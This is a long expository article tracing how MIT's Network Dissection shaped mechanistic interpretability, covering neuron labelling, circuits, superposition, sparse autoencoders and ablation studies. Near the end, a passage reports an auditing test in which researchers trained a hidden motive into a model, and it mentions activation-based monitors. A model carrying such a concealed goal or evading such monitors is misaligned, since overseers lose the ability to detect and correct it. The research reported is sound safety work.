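# How Antonio Torralba's network dissection work influenced mechanistic interpretability and the careers of his collaborators

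## Network Dissection and its place in Chris Olah's circuits work

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its output by working out what each internal part responds to and how the parts combine. Network Dissection, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 2017, is one of the field's early measuring tools. It labels a single part of an image-recognition network with a word such as "lamp" or "striped" and scores how well the word fits. David Bau and Bolei Zhou, then doctoral students, led the work. In the same years, Chris Olah studied the internal parts of similar networks, first at Google and then at OpenAI, and his "circuits" research introduced much of the vocabulary that the field still uses.

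Antonio Torralba, the senior figure on the MIT side, is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science who works on computer vision. His group helped build Places, a very large collection of photographs sorted by type of scene, and from 2014 it studied what the individual parts of networks trained on Places had learned.

### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

These networks are convolutional, and each convolutional layer has a set of small filters. Each filter slides over the image or the previous layer's output and computes one number at every position, producing a coarse map with high values where the filter's pattern is present. A filter and its map together are called a unit, or channel. In AlexNet, the 2012 design used in most of these experiments, the fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 units, each with a 13-by-13 map.

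Training adjusts a network's units to make its final answer more accurate, without specifying what each unit should detect. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined a network that had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene. The training labels named only the scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", and not the objects in it.

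They first took photographs that the network classified correctly and removed segments one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least reduced the score for the correct answer, until the network's answer changed. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs, and paintings remained in 81% of the art gallery photographs. The network therefore seemed to depend on objects, so they next looked for where it represented them.

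Zhou and colleagues searched a set of about 200,000 images for those that activated each unit most strongly. They covered small patches of each of these images in turn to find the region the unit depended on. They then showed the top 60 cropped images for each unit to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and classified the theme as a colour, texture, surface, object part, object or scene.

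The workers found many object detectors in the last convolutional layer, including fifteen units for buildings, nine for people, and six for lamps, each detecting a different type of lamp. The same design trained on ImageNet, whose labels do name objects, had fewer object detectors. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in photographs of scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling scenes apart. Zhou and colleagues reported that 115 of the 256 units detected no object, and they left open whether those units detected textures or parts, or had just not finished learning.

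The top 60 images out of 200,000 show only what activates a unit most strongly. The procedure also required people to look at every unit, which does not scale to networks with thousands of units per layer.

### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a fixed list of concepts and a formula. The list comes from Broden, a set of images that they assembled from five existing collections. People had already marked these images, mostly pixel by pixel, with the objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes in them, and software added one of eleven colour names to every pixel. Broden covers 1,197 concepts. The method then runs as follows:

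1. Pass every Broden image through the network and record the unit's map for each.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, counted over the whole data set.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and keep the positions at or above that level. These form the unit's mask.
4. Compare the masks with the regions that people marked for each concept, adding up over all images that carry labels of that kind.
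5. Give the unit the best-scoring concept as its label, provided the score is above 0.04.

The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the mask and the concept share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |mask ∩ concept| / |mask ∪ concept|

Suppose, as an invented example, that the images have 1,000,000 positions in all, so the unit's mask covers 5,000 of them. If the concept "lamp" covers 8,000 positions and overlaps the mask on 1,000, the two together cover 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000. The IoU is then 1,000/12,000, or about 0.083, which is about twice the cut-off. The unit therefore counts as a lamp detector, although only 20% of its mask lies on lamps. An overlap of just over 500 positions, a tenth of the mask, would have been enough.

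A score of 0.083 is poor for a segmentation of lamps but still far above chance. Even a mask of 5,000 positions that fell entirely on lamps would score only 0.625, because lamps cover more positions than the mask does. A mask of that size scattered at random would overlap with lamps on about 40 positions and score 0.003.

The 0.5% level also affects which label a unit gets. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer journal version, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried looser levels and found that the labels drifted towards general concepts such as colours. One unit that picked out paintings and another that picked out horses were both relabelled "brown". A tight level gives more specific labels, but they describe only the units' rare strong responses.

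Bau and colleagues used Mechanical Turk again to test whether the labels made sense to people, this time with an AlexNet trained on Places. Raters saw 15 images per unit, with the active patches highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. At the last convolutional layer, they judged 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people. This comparison covers only the 194 of 256 units whose human labels had already been confirmed, so it does not test the method on the hard cases. Results were worse at lower layers, with 37% for automatic labels and 82% for human ones at the first layer. Within the last layer, raters judged only 39% of the automatic texture labels descriptive.

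The automatic score let the group compare whole networks, which would have been expensive with the 2014 procedure. They counted each network's "unique detectors", meaning the number of distinct concepts detected by at least one unit. ResNet, a much deeper design, had more unique detectors than AlexNet, and networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on objects. Networks that learned from unlabelled images, for instance by colouring in grey photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors.

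### The rotation experiment

A layer with 256 units describes each position in an image with 256 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, and a single unit is the simplest case. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random combinations looked as meaningful as individual units. If so, individual units would have no special status, and naming them would reveal little about how the network represents images.

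Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that meaningful concepts lie along most directions, and the units are interpretable only because any direction would be. The second is that interpretable directions are unusual, and training lines them up with the units. Rotating the axes distinguishes the two hypotheses. If the first is right, the rotated axes should match about as many concepts as the original ones, though perhaps different concepts. If the second is right, they should match fewer.

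If one unit responds to lamps and another to dogs, rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces new axes that are a scaled sum and a scaled difference of the old ones. The sum is high for lamps and for dogs, so no single word describes it. The rotation loses no information, because the old values can be calculated from the two new ones.

Accuracy cannot change for the same reason. Let f(x) be the layer's output on image x, g the rest of the network, and Q the rotation. If g is replaced with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), which first undoes the rotation, then g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), the original answer. The journal version added a practical check in which the later layers were trained afresh on the rotated output. They reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation.

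Rotation reduced interpretability. A full random rotation of AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it less. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on objects, and the number fell in both.

This is good evidence against the idea that all directions are equally interpretable. But the comparison was only with random directions, so it doesn't show that units are the best ones. A carefully chosen combination of units might match a concept better than any single unit does. The alignment also depends on training. Adding batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each layer's activity during training, raised accuracy slightly (from 50.0% to 50.5%) but clearly reduced the number of detectors. On the *Network Dissection* project page, Bau, Zhou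 and colleagues called the interpretable units "just a hint" that deep networks may not be wholly opaque.

### Are the labels too generous?

Timo Freiesleben of the University of Tübingen thinks the numbers do not support the claim that individual units represent human concepts. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), he points out that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and that the 0.04 cut-off is given without justification. By his account, only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, pass even that cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Other concepts match far too many units, with up to 37 ResNet units counting as airplane detectors.

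Bau and colleagues had already partly answered this objection in the 2017 paper, where they wrote that moving the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The stable ranking supports comparisons like "scene training gives more detectors than object training", but not the claim that unit 138 detects heads. Anyone relying on a particular label has to check that unit's own score, and preferably its images.

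The low peak scores are the weaker part of the objection, because the fixed mask size keeps scores down even for a unit that responds only to its concept. The unmatched concepts and units are harder to dismiss. Some of the gap must come from the list of concepts in Broden. Zhou and colleagues conceded in the journal version that the method misses concepts absent from Broden, such as the corner of a room, concepts finer than its categories, and concepts that several units represent jointly. But this also means that the count measures agreement with one vocabulary. Freiesleben also objects that overlap cannot show whether the network uses a unit for anything. Answering that objection required experiments in which the MIT group switched units off.

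### What reached Olah's work

The earliest connection predates Network Dissection and was a network that the MIT laboratory had trained on images of places. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used it to make the best-known "dreams" in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post. They also started from random noise and adjusted the image step by step until a network responded strongly to it. The resulting pictures could reveal mistakes that accuracy figures don't show. Images optimised for "dumbbell" included a weightlifter's arm, presumably because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without one.

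Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert discussed the rotation result in *Feature Visualization* (2017), a few months after Network Dissection appeared. They applied the optimised-image technique to every channel of GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier also known as InceptionV1, and asked whether the directions of single neurons should be any more interpretable than other directions. They cited both Szegedy's finding and the MIT one, and described their own experience as "broadly consistent with both results". Random directions often looked meaningful to them, but less often than single neurons did. They gave no count and hand-picked the random directions they displayed, so this is an informed impression that agrees with the MIT measurement but does not replicate it.

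The same article cites a 2015 paper in which Donglai Wei, Zhou, Torralba and William Freeman grouped a network's responses to training images and optimised one picture per group to show the different ways a class can look. This is a precedent in method from Torralba's group. Olah and colleagues discussed it, then used a simpler method, adding a term to the optimisation that makes several pictures for the same neuron differ from one another.

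The difference in approach was explicit by 2018, when Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The paper lists Network Dissection among its references and compares one of its displays with class activation mapping, a technique by Zhou and Torralba's group that highlights the image regions behind a classification. But Olah and his colleagues argued against reducing neurons to words, which they called "a lossy operation". GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in droop, length and surroundings, and a single word would merge them. Some patterns, such as the column of light where the sun hits rippling water, may have no good word at all. Their dictionary therefore pairs each neuron with an optimised picture instead of a label from a fixed list like Broden.

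Olah, Cammarata and colleagues set out the circuits programme in *Zoom In* (2020), making three claims that they labelled speculative. The first is that features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, often individual neurons. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which people can read and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks. *Zoom In* describes researchers as divided on whether meaningful neurons exist, and cites both the 2014 paper and Network Dissection among the work reporting them. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk based on the same project, Olah also listed the 2014 paper with the literature on meaningful neurons and contrasted it with sceptical literature.

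The circuits group then interpreted the weights between neurons, which the MIT papers had not done. A weight means little until one knows what both of the neurons it connects detect. The early curve detectors in InceptionV1 connect to later ones through small grids of weights. The positive weights in each grid lie along a curve, so the later neuron detects short pieces of curve at each point of a longer one. A car detector responds to window features at the top of its field and wheel features at the bottom. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors detect curves, one of which used a version whose weights they had set by hand. They also found neurons that detect fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, a concept no one had put on a list. These neurons probably help locate the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds.

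The journal version of Network Dissection took a small step in this direction. It explained single predictions by multiplying each labelled unit's activity by the weight that a simple final classifier gave it. This explains the last step of a classification but not how the units themselves arise.

In the acknowledgements of *Zoom In*, Olah's group described all its work on InceptionV1 as "indebted to Alex Mordvintsev", and the credits of *Feature Visualization* trace all of that paper's experiments to code he wrote. Olah's group attributed the practice of looking at the images that excite a neuron, which the MIT group also used, to visual neuroscience. The long list of people thanked in *Zoom In* includes Hendrik Strobelt, a co-author of the MIT group's later work on units, but not Torralba, Bau or Zhou.

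Judging by the documents, the MIT work gave the circuits programme evidence and some data, but not a method. It found that single units match nameable things more often than random directions do, which made it reasonable to start with neurons. However, Olah and colleagues rested their case mainly on the thousands of hours they had spent looking at neurons. Some of the networks in which they saw the same low-level features recur were trained on Places365, a later edition of the MIT scene collection Places.

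### The cat-and-car neuron

One neuron in GoogLeNet illustrates a difference between the two approaches. In 2017, Olah and colleagues found that channel 4e:55 responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, and took this as a sign that neurons may not be the right units of meaning. *Zoom In* made it the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. The pictures optimised to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no feature common to all three.

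Network Dissection would misdescribe such a neuron without any warning. Suppose that half of the mask in the invented example, 2,500 positions, falls on cats and the other half on cars. If cats cover 8,000 positions, "cat" scores 2,500/10,500, or 0.24, which is close to the best examples that the MIT group displayed. If cars cover slightly more positions, "car" scores slightly lower and is dropped, because the method keeps only the top label. Bau and colleagues knew that a unit could match several concepts but kept only one for their counts. They published examples from a GoogLeNet trained on places, including one unit that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets, under the heading "concept generalizations". That reading is plausible for horses and dogs but not for cats and cars.

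These neurons are also a serious problem for interpreting weights. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Olah and colleagues traced one case back through the layers of InceptionV1. The network first builds a clean car detector, then in the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. This is possible because a space with n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

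Superposition complicates the result of the rotation experiment. Units were easier to interpret than random directions, but if a network has more features than units, many features will correspond to directions that are not individual units, and labelling units, however carefully, will not find them. Olah said in the talk that his group understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 quite well, which fits this explanation. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders, which search for such directions automatically, to the same network and found that at least some of the neurons that had resisted interpretation help represent interpretable features.

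## Automatic labelling of neurons, from vision networks to language models

Network Dissection gives each unit a single label, which must come from a list of concepts whose regions people have already marked in images. From 2020 on, researchers loosened these restrictions one at a time, allowing labels that combine concepts, then free-text labels, and then labels that need no marked regions. Torralba's group did much of this work.

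### Logical combinations of concepts

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Jesse Mu of Stanford and Jacob Andreas of MIT kept Network Dissection's masks, 0.5% level and IoU score, but replaced the single concept with a logical formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their search starts from single concepts, adds one more at a time with AND, OR or NOT, and keeps the ten best-scoring formulas at each step. They presented the method as a generalisation of Network Dissection, and the two are identical when formulas are limited to one concept.

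A formula can capture both meanings of a unit that responds to cats and cars. In the earlier invented example, "cat" alone scored 0.24. "Cat OR car" covers about 16,000 positions, including all 5,000 in the unit's mask, so it scores 5,000/16,000, or 0.31, and replaces "cat" as the unit's label.

Mu and Andreas tested the method on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on Places365. The mean IoU of the best label rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some increase was to be expected, since longer formulas have more freedom to fit. Individual cases, such as unit 106, are more persuasive. Network Dissection labels that unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, while a ten-concept formula that covers pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields scores 0.17.

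They also read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. This took human judgement because a meaningful formula can look like a random list. For example, the unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

Two later papers address the remaining weaknesses. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that keeping only the best few formulas at each step can miss the best one overall, and that checking every formula would have taken Mu and Andreas 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model instead of people to mark the regions, so users can add concepts freely.

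### Descriptions in free text

Evan Hernandez, Sarah Schwettmann, Bau, Torralba, Andreas and a further colleague dropped the list of concepts in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Their method, MILAN, takes the image regions that activate a neuron most strongly and returns a phrase. To build it, they first paid people to describe such regions for thousands of neurons, then trained a captioning model on the answers. If E is the set of regions, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

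log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term rewards descriptions that fit the regions. The second, weighted by λ, penalises descriptions that are likely for any regions, such as "objects".

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on the descriptions for some networks and compared its output with human descriptions for others. It agreed with people better than Network Dissection or Mu and Andreas's logical formulas did. The paper places MILAN in a line of work that includes both earlier methods, so there is written evidence of the influence as well as personal ties.

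MILAN still depends on human descriptions for its training. Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng of the University of California, San Diego, removed that requirement in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) by using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. The method needs only a neuron, a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, which can run to many thousands. It records the neuron's activity on each image, has CLIP score each image against each word, and returns the word whose scores most closely track the neuron's activity. Like network dissection, it chooses labels from a list, but anyone can extend this list by typing in more words. Because CLIP-Dissect compares whole images, it loses the information about where in the image the neuron was active.

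Oikarinen and Weng tested their labels on neurons in a classifier's last layer, where the correct label is known because training ties each neuron to one class. Lily Weng's lab used the same test for a later method, Describe-and-Dissect, which beat MILAN on three measures of text similarity, by margins from 0.008 to 0.18. The test is clean, but it covers only the easiest neurons in the network. Hidden neurons have no known correct label, and comparing labels with human descriptions proved a poor substitute. The lab found that giving every neuron the same description could outscore the real methods on MILAN's human annotations.

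### An agent that runs its own experiments

All of these methods use a fixed set of images. A unit that responds to lamps in photographs might be responding to the shade, the glow or the bedside table, and if these always appear together in the set, the methods cannot distinguish between them.

MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham, Schwettmann, Torralba and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2024, can make new images to test what a unit responds to. It connects a language model that also accepts images (originally a version of GPT-4) to a set of tools. One tool returns the images that activate the unit most, another generates images from a written prompt, a third edits an existing image, and a fourth measures the unit's activity on the images the model has made. The model writes code to call these tools, then reads the results, revises its hypothesis and repeats the process. In the lamp example, it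 could edit out the shade and check whether the activity falls. It finishes by writing a description of the unit and a short label.

The MIT group tested MAIA on synthetic neurons whose behaviour they had set themselves, and on real neurons. For the real ones, they checked how well a description predicted the neuron's response to new images. MAIA generally did better than MILAN and about as well as human experts with the same tools.

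Other researchers have reused MAIA directly. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent, SAIA, with an interface based on MAIA's, and *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a MAIA agent for up to 25 rounds to label a single learned concept.

### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2

Mu and Andreas had already applied dissection to language in 2020. They examined 1,024 neurons in a small network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, using words and parts of speech as concepts. Many neurons matched crude rules. One was active when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and it made the network more likely to answer "contradiction". The better a rule fitted a neuron, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60, compared with +0.31 in the vision network).

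Three years later, in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) dropped the list of concepts for text as well. They covered all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Such a neuron gives one number for each token, meaning a word or piece of a word. The procedure has three steps:

1. Explain. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activity marked at every token, and writes a short explanation such as "references to films".
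2. Simulate. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and fresh passages, and predicts the activity at every token.
3. Score. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and around 0 if they are useless. Unlike IoU, it uses the full range of a neuron's activity, not just the strongest responses. The two scores are also on very different scales. The lamp unit's IoU of 0.083 comfortably passes in Network Dissection, but it corresponds to a correlation of only 0.15 if the unit's mask and the lamp regions are written as ones and zeros. A mask that fell entirely on lamps would reach a correlation of 0.79.

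OpenAI reported a score of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent, and most of those were "not very interesting". The vast majority of all neurons scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its explanations, but human explanations were still better. The method also doesn't measure a neuron's effect on the model's output. For example, a neuron active on full stops might make a capital letter more likely to come next, or it might count sentences.

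Even high scores seem to overstate how accurate the explanations are. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons were active on all and only the text their explanations described. Among the 0.6% of neurons with the highest-scoring explanations, precision was 0.64, where 1 would mean no false positives. Interventions on the neurons also gave little evidence that they played the causal role their explanations implied.

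The documented influences on this study come more from the circuits group than from MIT. Bills and colleagues credit the initial idea to Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, and thank Olah, but none of the MIT researchers, for discussions. Still, the method closely resembles Network Dissection, since both label every unit, compute a score for each and publish the whole table. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) teach the OpenAI study and MAIA side by side in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes from Bau's laboratory.

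### Why one label is often not enough

One explanation for the low scores is superposition. Olah had by then co-founded Anthropic, and he and colleagues there, led by Nelson Elhage, built networks small enough to show the effect completely in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Each network squeezes a list of features x into a smaller number of neurons h and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

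Here W holds the weights, b is an adjustable constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The smallest case has two features and one neuron, with h = x₁ − x₂ and b = 0. If only the first feature is present, h is positive, and the network rebuilds x₁ correctly and gives zero for x₂. If only the second is present, h is negative and the reverse happens. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel.

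When Elhage and colleagues made every feature common, so that features often occurred together and could interfere with one another, the trained networks kept the most important features and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had neurons. One network represented five features with two neurons by arranging them as the corners of a regular pentagon. Whatever the pentagon's orientation, each neuron's value depends on at least four of the five features, so no single label can be right for either neuron.

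Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the hidden features. An autoencoder takes a layer's activity a, computes a much longer list of feature values f, and rebuilds the activity from it:

f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ),  â = W_d f + b_d

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λΣf, where the first term is the error in reconstructing the layer's activations and the second keeps most features at zero for any given input. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer, learned in training rather than chosen at random as in the MIT rotation experiment. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which raters found much easier to interpret than the neurons.

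Researchers no longer focused on neurons, but they still labelled one item at a time. An autoencoder for a large model can have millions of features, too many for people to read. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source pipeline from the research group EleutherAI that labels these features with a language model, much as OpenAI had labelled neurons. One version of the prompt also lists the tokens that a feature makes more likely next, which provides some of the missing information about its effects.

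Cammarata now thinks the field abandoned neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that he and others misread the cat-and-car neuron and similar cases. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but he finds that 99–100% are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. He blames the original design and weak tools, not superposition, and says that most neurons in far larger language models are now understandable too. He calls this a working hypothesis, and which neurons count as "understandable" is partly his own judgement. His change of mind still carries some weight because he helped produce the evidence that turned researchers away from neurons.

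### Schwettmann and Transluce

Schwettmann, an author of both MILAN and MAIA, left MIT to co-found Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Her work there is the most direct continuation of the MIT labelling project in language models. She was a lead author of *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with roughly 459,000 neurons.

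They kept OpenAI's loop but reduced the compute it needed. A language model proposes several descriptions of a neuron, a simulator predicts the neuron's activity from each one, and the researchers keep the description whose predictions best match the real activity. They then trained a model of only 8 billion parameters on these descriptions to write good ones directly. On automated measures, its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. This is an advance on 2023, when GPT-4 did worse than people, though any fault in the automated measures would also affect this result.

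### Testing the tests

Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Weng examined those measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). They put many of them into one mathematical framework and proposed two sanity checks. One randomly removes half of the correct labels for a concept, and the other adds wrong labels until the number of labels doubles. A good measure's score should drop in both cases, because the labels are much worse.

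The lamp example shows how a measure can fail. Removing half of the lamp labels cuts the IoU from 0.083 to 0.059, and doubling them at random cuts it to 0.052. IoU passes both checks because it falls each time. The share of the mask that lies on lamps falls from 20% to 10% in the first check but stays at about 21% in the second, so it cannot detect a label that is too broad. Accuracy, the share of positions where mask and label agree, fails the first check because it rises from 98.9% to 99.2%.

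Many commonly used measures failed at least one check. IoU, used in Network Dissection, and correlation, used by OpenAI, were among those that passed, which supports both methods, though the choice of test inputs also matters. EleutherAI found that simulation scoring favours recall, meaning that it rewards a label for covering cases where the neuron is active more than it penalises the label for covering other cases. If most test passages activate the neuron, a broad label like "words" has few chances to be wrong.

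One remedy, used in *CoSy* (2024), is to generate images from a neuron's description and check whether they activate the neuron more than control images do. Another is to return to human raters. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a later paper by Oikarinen, budgets three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 for each pair of neuron and explanation. Even then, the expected error in the estimated correlation is 20–25%. Checking all of Llama's neurons this way would cost about a million dollars.

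### Describing a whole state in words

Some of the most ambitious recent work translates all of a layer's activations at one token into text, rather than labelling individual parts. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about these activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing.

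*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) took automatic labelling furthest. Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 study, also worked on this one, at Anthropic. One language model turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, a second turns the paragraphs back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. The first model would produce nonsense if it began untrained, so the researchers first train both models on Claude's summaries of text. The finished pairs recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

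This reward doesn't require the text to be true, so most of the paper consists of tests. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French barely hurt the reconstruction, which suggests that the information is carried by the text's ordinary meaning rather than a private code. The researchers also took the description of a state in which Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit to a mouse. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into states and added the difference to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

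In another test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool and under 3% of the time with other interpretability tools, in both cases without access to the training data.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean royal records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than details, as are claims that recur over neighbouring tokens compared with isolated ones. Researchers can check claims about the input against the text, but they can't check claims about what the model is planning this way, and the describing model may have inferred those instead of reading them from the state. A sparse autoencoder leaves less room for this kind of invention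 because it computes each feature with a simple formula. The new method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates about 500 tokens for every state it describes.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains how Anthropic weighs these strengths and faults. Jack Lindsey's team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how they interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. In December 2026 he wrote that the team now puts more of its effort into safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools in production, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

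## From GAN Dissection to editing facts in language models

Researchers usually test whether a network uses a labelled unit by ablating it (setting it to zero), then running the network again and measuring what it can no longer do.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ran this test at DeepMind, and their result seemed to count against studying individual units. They gave each unit a selectivity score:

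selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1. They then ablated the units one at a time. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage.

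The MIT group replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). They agreed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but argued that importance has to be measured class by class. When they ablated a bed unit in an AlexNet trained on Places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom". With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by just 0.06 points.

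The largest of 365 accuracy drops will look big for many units, so its size alone is weak evidence. The match between the affected classes and what the units responded to is more convincing. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring". Ablating the ten units most important to a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while ablating random units made almost no difference.

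Leavitt and Morcos (2020) then pointed out, in *Selectivity considered harmful*, that ablation shows only what a trained network relies on, not what it needed to learn, so they penalised class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from this work that networks do not need class-selective units, which may be "a red herring". That is fair for classes, but a bed detector serves several classes, and Morcos and colleagues had said in 2018 that they did not examine selectivity for features like beds.

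*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports the MIT group's fullest test. They used VGG-16, a classifier with 512 units in its last convolutional layer, and tested each class on a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the four most important units for "ski resort" cut accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7%, though the network could no longer recognise much else. Removing the top 20 units for other classes had a similar effect, reducing accuracy on those classes to an average of 53.0%.

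Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much accuracy fell when they were removed, and looked at their labels afterwards. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Units that were important to many classes also tended to have higher IoU scores. This is good evidence that labelled units contribute to the network's classifications, although choosing units by label alone and predicting which classes would lose accuracy would have been a harder test.

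### Removing and adding objects in generated images

The effect of switching a unit on or off in an image generator is visible in the picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn random numbers into realistic images by competing with a second network trained to spot fakes. The output of a middle layer must contain all the information the later layers use to draw a tree, but it was not known whether a few units held that information.

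Nobody had marked the objects in these new images, so the researchers used segmentation software to find them, then matched units to objects by IoU. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many shapes and colours with an IoU of 0.34. But a unit that matches tables may not cause them, so they also forced sets of units off (to zero) and on (to a fixed value typical of the object). The average causal effect of a set U on an object class c is

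δ(U→c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

where s_c indicates whether the object appears at the altered place, and E averages over images and places. If trees appeared at 60% of places with the units on and at 10% with them off, the effect would be 0.5, before an adjustment for how common trees are.

Most objects depended on more than one unit, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. The researchers therefore gave each unit a coefficient α between 0 and 1 that set how strongly to force it, and optimised all the coefficients together by gradient descent. The optimisation favoured a large causal effect and penalised large coefficients, so that few units stayed in use. They then selected the units with the highest coefficients.

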